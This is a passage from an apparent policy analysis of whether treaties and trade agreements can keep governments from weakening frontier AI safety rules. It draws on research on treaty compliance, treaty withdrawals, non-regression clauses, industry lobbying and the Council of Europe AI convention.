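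Politics also helps explain why the preemption clause became milder with each version. Critics of the first draft probably did the most to bring about the July change. One supporter credited "substantial engagement and feedback" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The November outline came out sixteen days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, which suggests that the election helped. However, Trahan may have wanted a floor all along and lacked the votes for one.

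In the United States in 2026, the short-term incentives that normally favour weaker rules partly favoured stricter ones, because the danger was in the news and voters disliked the industry. Money did not reliably overcome these pressures. It seems to matter more when few people are watching, as when Hochul and legislative leaders negotiated the final terms of the RAISE Act in private.

Public attention could fade as quickly as it grew. If a year passes without a serious incident, or if voters come to worry more about unemployment than AI, members of Congress who supported strict rules in November 2026 will have less reason to defend them against companies that have not lost interest. A legislature that wanted to commit itself to strict rules would do best to act while voters are still alarmed, though it is also most likely to write them hastily then.

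## Do treaties stop governments from reversing course?

A government that adopts strict frontier safety rules while voters are alarmed could also promise other countries that it will keep them. Nobody can yet test whether it would keep that promise once the alarm passed, because no frontier safety treaty is in force. But governments have signed, broken and left treaties on trade, money, weapons and pollution for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

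### Easy promises are easy to keep

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. By the mid-1990s, several scholars had concluded that treaties need little enforcement. They thought most violations came from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events rather than bad faith.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to sign, and that those unwilling to punish cheating may sign only treaties that require little of them. In their analogy, a school district cuts orchestra rehearsals. A school board member hears no more mistakes at its concerts than in a district that kept rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing is useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

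On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, or how far it moves governments from what they would have done without it. In the model Downs and colleagues use, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. They can protect a 5% cut by threatening just two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

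The logic also applies outside trade. Suppose a government gains T by cheating once and then loses B in each period of punishment. If it values each period at a fraction d of the one before, n periods of punishment deter it only if

T ≤ B(d + d² + … + dⁿ)

If a government values each period 95% as much as the one before (d = 0.95, as in the tariff model), permanent punishment can deter it from cheating for a gain of up to 19B. If a politician values each period only half as much as the one before, permanent punishment can deter cheating only for gains of up to B. Short-sighted governments therefore need much harsher penalties to deter them, and they are also the most likely to roll back a safety rule.

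Many treaties look shallow. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits them. Where cooperation deepened over time, as in world trade and the European Union, members also strengthened enforcement. A demanding naval treaty between the world wars lacked such enforcement, and its members cheated. It limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed about 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. These are selected examples, and Downs and colleagues call their measure of depth crude.

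A treaty against weakening AI safety rules would constrain governments more over time. Governments that promise to keep their existing rules don't have to change anything when they sign, and the promise constrains a government only when it wants to drop a rule. Years of perfect compliance before then would not be evidence that the treaty worked.

### A promise about money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has long let its members promise not to reverse a policy. A country that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's founding treaty may not restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. If a company owes money to a foreign supplier, for instance, its government must let it buy the foreign currency. Countries usually remove their restrictions first and then promise not to bring them back. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and a government that runs short of foreign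 currency will be tempted to restrict payments again.

The IMF rarely punishes governments that restrict payments after signing an agreement not to. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that investors and traders enforce such agreements instead, because a government that breaks a legal promise loses its reputation for predictable policy. She found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other countries to restrict payments. Governments also complied more when others in their region did. Simmons expected this, because investors learn little about a government from a violation that many of its neighbours share, and they can't easily punish them all.

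But signatories already differed from other countries before they signed. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But among the countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF generally encouraged countries to sign only once they had removed most or all of their restrictions.

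Von Stein therefore built a model that estimates the decision to sign and the decision to restrict together. It allows for hidden factors, such as a government's belief in open markets, that could affect both. In this model, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect afterwards. She calculated that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect the ordinary method credited to the treaty. On her reading, Article VIII mostly screens countries, because preparing to sign takes so much effort that only governments that intend to comply will do it.

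Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign sincerely and later face a crisis it did not foresee, and its signature then makes giving in harder. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model was positive only for countries that had already signed, so the method could not produce reliable estimates. When they switched off the correction for hidden factors and left the rest of her model alone, the effect in the second year rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the fall from 27 points therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

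Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with non-signatories that had similar records on restrictions, income, trade and openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1). They found close matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories in this part of the study, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences.

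The reply weakens the claim that selection explains nearly everything, but it does not show that the promise restrained governments for long, because the matched comparison ends one year after signing. Even without the correction, von Stein's model gives an effect of only about two points from the third year without restrictions onward. This may be because countries seldom bring restrictions back after three years without them, so the treaty has little to prevent. A frontier AI safety rule would need protection for much longer, and from companies with a lasting interest in weakening it.

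### Evidence from 224 studies

Article VIII is one clause in one treaty. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues looked for every study that had quantified a treaty's effects. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team found 224 such studies among 24,096 records. Only 82 could be included in the combined statistical analysis. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that the work covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

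The studies covered treaties in six fields, and only those on trade and finance had measurable success in achieving their aims. The other five fields were the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. Studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

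The team compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to make these treaties more effective. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed the comparison by enforcement, so the team planned it before seeing the results.

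If the same holds for AI, the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed would be a poor safeguard, because it relies on testing and lists no penalty. The review also gives some support to a small agreement over a global one, since treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have weaker effects. Negotiators may have had to weaken the terms until everyone could accept them.

The review is seriously limited as evidence about rollback, mainly because the studies measured whether treaties achieved their aims, such as reducing child labour, rather than whether governments kept particular rules in place. A treaty that protected a weak rule from repeal for decades could still count as a failure.

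To compare such different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A small effect in a large study can get a higher score than a big effect in a small one, so the scores do not show how large the treaties' effects were. The selection problem also affects the comparison of design features, because governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already plan to comply. Where researchers found no effect, the cause may have been poor data. Poirier and Hoffman call for better and broader studies.

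Studies that measured treaties' effects from the date of signature found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman see this as a sign that negotiation and social pressure may matter more than legal obligation. If so, a treaty might do less to restrain a later government, because the people who took part in the negotiations may have left office by then.

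### How governments leave

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties since 1945. Each withdrawal was one country leaving one treaty, so if the treaties averaged 20 members, about 1.4% of memberships would have ended this way. Some exits are routine. For example, a country that ratifies a revised convention of the International Labour Organization usually leaves the older version automatically.

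Helfer argued that withdrawal clauses can make cooperation easier, because governments accept more demanding terms when they know they can get out. A government can also use the threat of leaving to renegotiate. A low rate of withdrawal is only weak evidence that treaties restrain governments, because those that dislike a treaty may ignore it or get it changed instead of leaving.

Governments can formally leave a treaty with few consequences, as recent withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the Ottawa Convention show. The Paris Agreement is the main global treaty on climate change, and the Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines.

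| Withdrawal | Notice period | Notice given | Took effect | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States from Paris, first time | One year, after three years as a member | November 2019 | November 2020 | Unfair burden on the American economy |
| United States from Paris, second time | One year | January 2025 | January 2026 | Unfair burden on the country and its taxpayers |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the mine ban | Six months | June 2025 | December 2025 | Military threat from Russia and Belarus |
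| Finland from the mine ban | Six months | July 2025 | January 2026 | Military threat from Russia |
| Poland from the mine ban | Six months | August 2025 | February 2026 | Military threat from Russia and Belarus |

The United States faced no legal penalty for leaving the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's three-year wait delayed the first exit, which President Trump announced in June 2017, until the day after the 2020 election. His successor rejoined on taking office, so the country was outside the agreement for only 107 days. A waiting period that runs past an election gives voters a chance to reverse the decision.

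Membership in the Paris Agreement did not protect American climate rules. In June 2019, while the country was still bound by the agreement, the Trump administration repealed the main federal limits on emissions from power stations, which the Supreme Court had suspended before they could take effect. The repeal did not break the agreement, because each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. In 2025 Trump ordered officials to treat the second withdrawal as effective immediately, regardless of the required notice period.

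Trump could leave without a vote in Congress, much as President Obama had joined without one. American presidents have also left treaties that the Senate had approved. Congress can make withdrawal harder. A 2023 law bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law could protect an AI treaty from unilateral withdrawal, though a president might challenge the law in court.

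The mine ban treaty had more than 160 members, and none had left before 2025. The five countries that then left all border Russia, which never joined. Humanitarian organisations and other members criticised them, but nobody imposed sanctions. The Baltic states and Poland had jointly announced their plans to leave, which probably made each look less like an outlier.

For the countries that left the landmine treaty, the biggest practical loss was the mines they had destroyed to comply with it. Finland had destroyed more than a million by the end of 2015 and now has to buy or make new ones. A treaty that requires members to destroy or give up equipment can keep restraining them after it stops being legally binding. The withdrawal clause in the MIRI draft relies on the same effect, since a departing country would lose its large chip clusters.

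The Ottawa Convention also prevents a withdrawal from taking effect while the withdrawing country is at war. Ukraine tried to get around this in July 2025 by declaring that it had suspended its membership, a step the convention does not provide for. A ban on leaving during a crisis is therefore least likely to hold when a government thinks its survival is at stake. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a member believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

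### Clauses against lower protection

Trade negotiators sometimes add non-regression clauses because they fear that a country will relax its labour or environmental laws to give its exporters an advantage. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom, which took effect in 2021, is a strong example. Neither side may reduce labour and social protection below the level in place at the end of 2020, and ineffective enforcement of the law counts as a reduction. If a panel of experts finds a breach and the side at fault does not correct it, the other side can suspend some of its own obligations. A similar clause covers the environment and climate.

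But the labour clause applies only when a government lowers protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties". It also leaves each side reasonable discretion over how to divide its enforcement budget.

A similar condition decided the first labour dispute to reach arbitration under a trade agreement. In 2008, American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not protecting workers who organised. The United States took up the case under its trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. To win, it had to prove that Guatemala had repeatedly failed to enforce its labour law and that these failures had affected trade.

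In June 2017 the panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders at eight workplaces, where employers had dismissed 74 workers, but it rejected the United States' claim. The United States had to show that the failures gave employers some competitive advantage in trade, though it did not have to prove that prices or sales had changed. The panel thought the United States had shown such an advantage for only one employer, and one case did not amount to a repeated failure.

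A complaint about an AI rule could fail for the same reasons. There are only five to ten frontier developers, so the whole problem might be a single waiver for one of them, which would not count as repeated. These companies trade worldwide, but one that earns billions gains little competitive advantage by skipping a test that would have cost a few million dollars. The harm that matters is the added risk of a catastrophe, which has nothing to do with exports.

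Later agreements have made such complaints easier. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, a panel presumes that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. In 2021, a panel in a dispute between the European Union and South Korea held that a promise to respect basic labour rights applied regardless of any effect on trade.

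A treaty may also fail to stop a government from delaying duties that have not yet begun. If a clause protects only the level of protection "in place" on a certain date, the government can argue that such duties gave no protection to lose. Under an ordinary clause of this type, the EU could have used that argument to defend its postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The environmental part of the EU-UK agreement partly deals with this problem by also protecting targets that were already in law but that governments did not have to meet until later.

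| Way to weaken an AI rule | Why an ordinary clause might miss it | What the clause would need |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone a duty before it begins | No protection is in place yet | A list of adopted duties with their start dates |
| Cut the regulator's staff | Governments have discretion over budgets | A minimum amount of enforcement, such as an examination of every covered model |
| Waive a test for one developer | One waiver is not a repeated failure | A rule that a single waiver is a breach |
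| Raise the computation threshold | The duty itself has not changed | A limit on how far the threshold can move |
| Use any of these without affecting trade | The complaining country must prove an effect on trade | No trade condition |

A clause that covered all this might read: "No party shall repeal, postpone, narrow, waive or fail to enforce a duty listed in the annex, whether or not that duty has begun to apply and whether or not trade is affected." Such a clause would also block sensible corrections, so negotiators would need to add an exception for equivalent protection, like the one in the 2026 amendments to the AI Act.

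The clause would also need deadlines, because a panel would have to rule within a few months to make any difference. The ruling on Guatemala came nine years after the unions' complaint, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties by 16 months at most. A government would also have to bring the case, and none would if every member wanted to relax its rules, as when EU members relaxed theirs jointly. Negotiators could avoid this by letting an international agency or private groups bring cases, but governments rarely grant that power.

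### Waiting for the largest member

Governments can also weaken an agreement by waiting for one another to carry it out. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must have to absorb losses, but these have no legal force until each member adopts them. In December 2017 the committee completed the last part of its reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. Members were to apply that part from January 2022, but the committee postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

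American regulators were already late when they published their version in July 2023. The largest banks campaigned hard against it. In September 2024 the official in charge of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve outlined a milder version, which would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 9% instead of 19%. The regulators had not adopted a final rule by the end of that year.

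Others then used the American delay to justify their own. In January 2025 British regulators postponed their rules by a year, to January 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about American timing. The European Union applied most of the package in January 2025 but twice postponed the part on trading risks, eventually to January 2027, so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage. Canada put off a planned tightening indefinitely.

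Simmons found the same pattern in monetary policy on a smaller, regional scale. Once an important member falls behind, the others lose less by doing the same, and banks in each country can point to delays elsewhere. The United States would probably play the same role in an AI agreement, because most of the leading developers are American. If it delayed a testing requirement, European and Asian companies would ask their own governments for the same delay.

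But the delays were not inevitable. Switzerland applied the full package in January 2025, and most large economies had adopted the committee's earlier standards without being legally required to. The case also doesn't show what a binding treaty would have done. A treaty would have made the American delay a violation, but British and European banks would have faced the same competition from American ones. To stop such a chain of delays, an agreement would need to penalize the first member to fall behind, and the other members would have to be willing to use that penalty against their largest partner.

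### When treaties have held

American steel tariffs allow a rough comparison of the same promise with and without working enforcement. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel to help domestic producers. The World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union was ready to retaliate with tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including products from states important to the next election, and Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month of the ruling.

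In December 2022, a WTO panel ruled against the steel tariffs that the United States had imposed in 2018, but the United States rejected the ruling and kept them. By then the WTO's appeals body had been unable to hear cases for three years, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The comparison with the earlier steel tariffs is imperfect, since the 2018 tariffs had a national security justification and support in both parties. Still, the case suggests that a government that finds a treaty inconvenient may disable the treaty's court instead of leaving the treaty. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to fill vacancies and decide cases without every member's agreement.

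The Montreal Protocol has lasted better. It may have begun by confirming cuts that companies were already making, but members later tightened it many times and ended nearly all production of the listed chemicals. The treaty bars members from trading those chemicals with countries outside it, and a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can speed up the cuts for all members. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so some gained from the ban.

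Outsiders can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

These cases suggest that treaties hold best when other countries can see a breach and have a penalty they are willing to use, and when some companies would lose if the rules disappeared. Breaches of limits on AI training would be easier to detect than breaches of testing duties, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge the quality of a test. Whether any developer would lose from a rollback depends on the treaty. A developer that had already paid to comply might want to keep its rivals under the same rule.

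### A study that could settle it

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* comes close to the kind of study needed for AI rules. It tried to separate the effect of adopting the tobacco treaty from the effect of the anti-smoking policies the treaty recommends. It compared cigarette consumption after adoption with earlier trends and with forecasts, and found no sign that the treaty had sped up progress worldwide.

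A study of rollback would track individual legal duties instead of national totals. Researchers would record every repeal, delay, narrower definition and fall in enforcement. They would then compare duties covered by a treaty with similar uncovered duties in the same country, so that both groups faced the same government and economic conditions. To reduce the selection problem, they would focus on times when a government had a new reason to weaken its rules, such as a change of ruling party or a recession.

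The EU-UK agreement could provide a first test of whether treaties stop governments from weakening rules. Its non-regression clauses cover labour and environmental rules but not, for example, most financial regulation. Researchers could compare how often Britain weakened covered and uncovered rules after 2021, allowing for any difference between the two groups before then. However, negotiators did not choose the covered fields at random, so even a clear difference might have causes other than the agreement.

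The main obstacle to testing whether treaties stop governments from weakening frontier AI rules is the small number of rules. If governments weakened 40% of unprotected duties within five years but only 20% of those protected by treaty, a study would need about 80 duties in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the European Union and three American states have frontier safety laws, and a single amendment can change many of their duties at once. Researchers would have to begin with older fields with many more rules, such as chemicals, aviation and banking.

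## Can industry shape the agreement itself?

A treaty protects only what its negotiators wrote into it, however faithfully governments keep it. Companies that expect the terms to last have the most reason to lobby before governments sign, as the owners of immovable capital do in Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare's model. Critics also say that the public sees less of this lobbying than of lobbying over domestic laws. Legislatures usually publish bills and hold recorded votes, whereas diplomats often negotiate in private. A parliament can then only accept or reject the finished text.

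The economist Dani Rodrik has raised this worry about trade agreements. When they dealt mainly with tariffs, exporters who wanted open markets counterbalanced firms that wanted protection. Newer agreements also cover domestic rules, and Rodrik (2018), in *What Do Trade Agreements Really Do?*, warns that they may strengthen other special interests, such as international banks, drug companies and multinationals. His main example is patent rules. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Why Free Trade Agreements Serve Corporations First*, he shows that multinationals got them into trade talks through intensive lobbying, campaign donations and public relations. But he also thinks trade agreements could raise labour or environmental standards worldwide.

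### When lobbies agree and when they don't

In *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?*, Maggi and Ossa (2020) worked out when each result is likely. Their model has many small countries, whose governments give extra weight to producers' profits because producers lobby them. It separates product standards, which limit what people may sell in a country, from process standards, which limit how firms may produce things there.

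If one small country demands cleaner cars, its own buyers pay the extra cost, because carmakers can get the world price elsewhere. Carmakers therefore gain nothing by lobbying that country alone. But if many countries relax their standards together, demand rises, the world price goes up and every carmaker gains. International talks thus give all carmakers a reason to lobby for looser standards.

With process standards, producers in different countries have conflicting interests. A strict rule on factory pollution raises costs for local producers, so they lobby against it at home. The same rule abroad reduces foreign supply and raises the price they can charge, so they favor it there. In negotiations, the lobbies' influence therefore partly cancels out.

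The table shows an example calculated from their formulas. The countries are identical, and the harm from pollution and the sensitivity of supply and demand to price are all set to 1. An extra weight of 4 means the government counts a unit of profit five times as much as any other unit of benefit.

| Extra weight on profits | Type of standard | Pollution allowed per unit, without and with agreement | Public benefit as a share of the best possible, without and with agreement |
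|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0.62, 0.78 | 95.8%, 100% |
| 0.5 | Product | 0.62, 0.90 | 95.8%, 98.3% |
| 0.5 | Process | 0.82, 0.90 | 99.8%, 98.3% |
| 4 | Product | 0.62, 1.50 | 95.8%, 55.7% |
| 4 | Process | 1.79, 1.50 | 24.6%, 55.7% |

With strong lobbying, the agreement on product standards cuts the public benefit by about two fifths, while the one on process standards more than doubles it. In this example, an agreement on product standards harms the public when the extra weight is above about 0.85, and an agreement on process standards does so only when the weight is between about 0.25 and 1.

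That middle range exists because, in this model, countries without lobbies regulate slightly too strictly. A strict process standard in one country raises the world price, so factories elsewhere produce and pollute more. A little lobbying happens to correct the excess strictness, and an agreement then loosens the rules too far.

*The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (Maggi and Ossa, 2023), the published version, keeps both main results. If lobbies are strong enough, agreements on product standards deregulate too far, and agreements on process standards tighten the rules and benefit the public.

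The model probably makes product agreements look worse than they are. It assumes that lobbies cannot influence a single country's product standards, which is clearly untrue of the European Union or the United States. In a world of large countries, lobbies would already have weakened national rules, so an agreement would do less additional damage. The model also leaves out harm that crosses borders and governments' wish to bind themselves, either of which could make an agreement worthwhile despite strong lobbying. Maggi and Ossa therefore have more confidence in the narrower claim that industry influence makes an agreement on product standards less valuable, whether or not the agreement is good overall. *Harmonization...What Else?* (Maggi and Mrázová, 2024) uses a related model and finds only limited support for the popular complaint that corporate lobbying leads to harmful common rules.

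### Which case frontier AI resembles

Applying this model to AI is again an inference. A test that an AI system must pass before sale resembles a product standard. If a group of countries dropped the test, every developer selling there would gain, whether American or Chinese.

A limit on training is closer to a process standard, because it binds only developers that train models in the country that adopts it. An American developer would want China to limit training but not the United States, and a Chinese developer would want the reverse. Each would press its government to demand strict terms from the other side, so the agreement might end up stricter than any limit either country would adopt alone.

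Many frontier safety rules fit neither type. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers who want to sell a model in Europe to assess its risks during development, wherever that takes place. Maggi and Ossa mention rules of this kind, such as bans on goods made with child labour, but leave them out of their model. Since foreign and European developers face the same duty, they would probably all lobby to weaken it, much as producers would with a product standard.

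The conflict over training limits may also be weaker than in the model. A developer with data centres in several countries gains less from strict rules abroad, because some of those rules would apply to its own data centres. If all the leading developers in a negotiation are American, as they might be in an agreement between the United States and Europe, no rival lobby would oppose them.

Businesses that buy AI models could provide a different counterweight. Maggi and Ossa suggest that lobbies would conflict over standards for intermediate products, which one firm sells to another. A hospital supplier that builds on another company's AI model would rather have the developer do the safety work, as in the theoretical analysis by Laufer and colleagues.

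When Maggi and Ossa combine both types of rule, strong lobbying leads governments to loosen product standards and tighten process standards in the same agreement. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would limit training but make it easy to sell finished models. In the model, the public loses because countries accept looser product standards than they would choose alone. A floor could prevent much of that damage, because each country could keep its stricter standard and would want to. In practice, lobbies would also press each government separately, so a floor would help less than it does in the model.

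### Private companies in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the best available example of an AI treaty that became weaker during negotiation. The first public draft, from early 2023, covered AI systems developed or used by public or private bodies. The United States, a non-member that took part in the talks, wanted the convention to bind only public bodies unless a country chose to include companies. Britain and Canada, among others, leaned the same way, while the European Commission wanted companies covered.

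The final text, from 2024, is a compromise. Every party must address the risks from private companies' AI, but it may either apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". That could mean a binding law or little more than a voluntary code. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so much of what a frontier developer does before release is probably outside it.

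The talks were also less open than a legislature would have been. In January 2023, Euractiv reported that, at the United States' request, governments had moved the drafting to a group that excluded campaigners. The American delegation did not want its negotiating positions made public. Campaigners could still comment in the full sessions. According to the Council of Europe, companies, civil society and academics took part in those sessions as observers.

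This is good evidence that a treaty can move decisions out of public view, but weak evidence that industry made those decisions. Companies benefited from the change, but no published record shows that they asked the American delegation for it. The United States also had its own reason to want the change, because it had no federal AI law to impose the treaty's duties on private companies and would have had to ask Congress for one. Companies had no seat in the drafting group, though they could lobby their governments at home. The delegations' records of meetings with companies would help settle the question.

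The weaker text has not led to quick ratification. North Macedonia and Albania signed in May and June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, but so far only the European Union has ratified it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's view that governments gain in reputation as soon as they sign, while the vague terms do not force them to change their laws. The article suggests that some governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which would begin to interpret the convention and monitor compliance once it was in force. The convention would not take effect immediately after the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

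### Clauses on source code

A little-noticed clause in a digital trade agreement can restrict later safety rules. Some governments have demanded to see source code, the text that programmers write to make software work, before letting foreign companies sell software. Companies fear that officials will pass the code to local competitors, so several trade agreements forbid such demands.

| Agreement | In force since | What governments may not demand | Main exceptions |
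|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP) | 2018 | Source code of mass-market software | Critical infrastructure; changes to code needed to comply with a law |
| United States, Mexico and Canada | 2020 | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | A specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
| European Union and United Kingdom | 2021 | Source code | Courts, competition cases and the safety of users online |

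Critics say these clauses could hinder AI audits. The legal scholar Kristina Irion argued in a 2021 study for German consumer organisations that a source-code clause could limit the European Union's ability to inspect AI systems. The exception in the North American agreement covers a "specific" examination. A regulator that suspects a developer of hiding a failed test could use this exception, but a law that required every developer to show regulators its code before each release might violate the clause. Even if the regulator would win a dispute, the threat of one might discourage it from asking for the code.

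Defenders answer that the exceptions leave regulators enough room and that companies need protection from theft. A clause that protects only source code may also leave the most important tests unrestricted. Most tests of a frontier model require auditors to query it, retrain it or examine its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Weights are not obviously source code, because no programmer wrote them. The case is less clear for a clause that also protects algorithms. No trade panel has decided whether a frontier audit violates one of these clauses.

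The AI Act lets the European Commission request a general-purpose model's source code, so Europe could face a real conflict if it accepted a strict clause without an exception for safety regulators. These clauses protect only foreign software, so they would not stop the United States from auditing American developers but could stop Canada or Mexico from auditing the same companies. Countries without frontier developers therefore give up more than they gain.

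Companies have not always got clauses on source code into trade agreements. In October 2023 the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew American support for one in talks at the World Trade Organization, to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The text that negotiators published in July 2024 had no such clause.

### American pressure on European rules

A government can also use trade to weaken another country's rules without signing an agreement. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burdened American companies. That June, Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after Trump had broken off trade talks over it. In August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules and to limit their access to American chips. That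 threat used chips to punish strict rules, whereas Belfield's penalty would use them to punish lax ones.

The pressure on Europe grew after the European Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, a law on online content. A few weeks later, the US State Department imposed sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to join X's court challenge to the fine, as Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports. But X had also moved to comply, and the Commission accepted its compliance plan in July.

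On 21 July 2026, 25 American lawmakers asked President Trump to open trade investigations into Europe's technology rules (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026). Three days later, he said his administration would investigate EU trade practices because of fines on technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He had apparently not formally opened the investigation by 28 November, when a partisan opinion piece was still urging him to do so (Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans*, 2026).

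That month Politico reported, citing three unnamed people, that American trade officials were preparing investigations of digital rules in the European Union, South Korea and Australia. The Korean broadcaster SBS covered that report in *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, which adds that South Korea had already promised in November 2025 that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The promise covers laws on online platforms. South Korea could break it by adopting a strict rule, whereas a safety treaty would be meant to prohibit countries from weakening their rules.

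Industry openly supports some of this pressure. When the European Union considered a digital services tax in November 2026, eleven technology trade associations warned that it could provoke retaliation (TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*). A company that cannot stop a foreign law can thus ask its own government to penalize the country that passed it.

These disputes mostly concern taxes, competition and online content, and none was specifically about the AI Act, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier safety. In the closest case, the American mission in Brussels sent a letter in April 2025 opposing the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Bloomberg. The Commission published the code anyway, and the duties on frontier models survived the 2026 amendments. Threats can still work by deterring officials from proposing rules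 that they expect to provoke tariffs.

A safety treaty would help a government resist such pressure only if enough other countries joined. A European Union bound by treaty could truthfully tell the United States that it was not free to relax a test. But the United States could still impose the tariffs, and the other parties would have to decide whether to share the losses.

### The treaty that keeps an industry out

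Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines the parties adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it and to make those meetings public. They also advise governments to reject voluntary agreements with the industry and to treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others.

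Negotiators had good reason to be suspicious of tobacco companies. In 2000 a committee of experts used the companies' own papers, many of them made public through American lawsuits, to show that the industry had worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization's tobacco programme. Researchers have no comparable archive for AI developers, so a lack of evidence that these developers shaped a treaty is only weak evidence that they didn't.

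Governments have applied Article 5.3 unevenly. The Philippines adopted detailed rules in 2010 that restrict officials' contact with the industry. The European Commission's health department publishes its meetings with tobacco lobbyists, but other departments have been much less thorough. In December 2023 the European Ombudsman said that the Commission's failure to make all such meetings transparent was maladministration. An anti-tobacco group publishes an index that rates countries on how well they keep the industry out of policy. The 2023 edition covered 90 countries and found that interference had increased in more countries than it had decreased. The ratings depend on campaigners' judgments and public reports, so a country that starts to disclose its meetings may look worse than one that hides them. The disappointing results for cigarette consumption discussed earlier concern the whole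 treaty and do not show whether tobacco laws would have been weaker without Article 5.3.

AI negotiators could not copy Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco convention as it stands. Its guidelines assume that the interests of tobacco companies and public health can never be reconciled, whereas AI has large benefits and some developers have supported safety laws. Health officials can also learn how harmful cigarettes are without asking manufacturers, but outsiders can learn what an unreleased AI model can do only if its developer reports it or lets someone test the model. Many of the people best qualified to judge those tests have worked for a developer or hope to, so a ban on anyone with industry ties would leave few experts.

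### Safeguards for an AI negotiation

Negotiators could instead require developers to supply facts but bar them from drafting. Developers would have to answer technical questions and give testers access to their models, but could not sit on national delegations, fund the secretariat's work or privately suggest treaty text. Experts would declare their shareholdings and past employers, and those who had recently worked for a developer would not work on clauses that directly affected it. Separating facts from lobbying is hard to enforce, because a developer that explains why a test is impractical may be supplying useful facts and lobbying at the same time.

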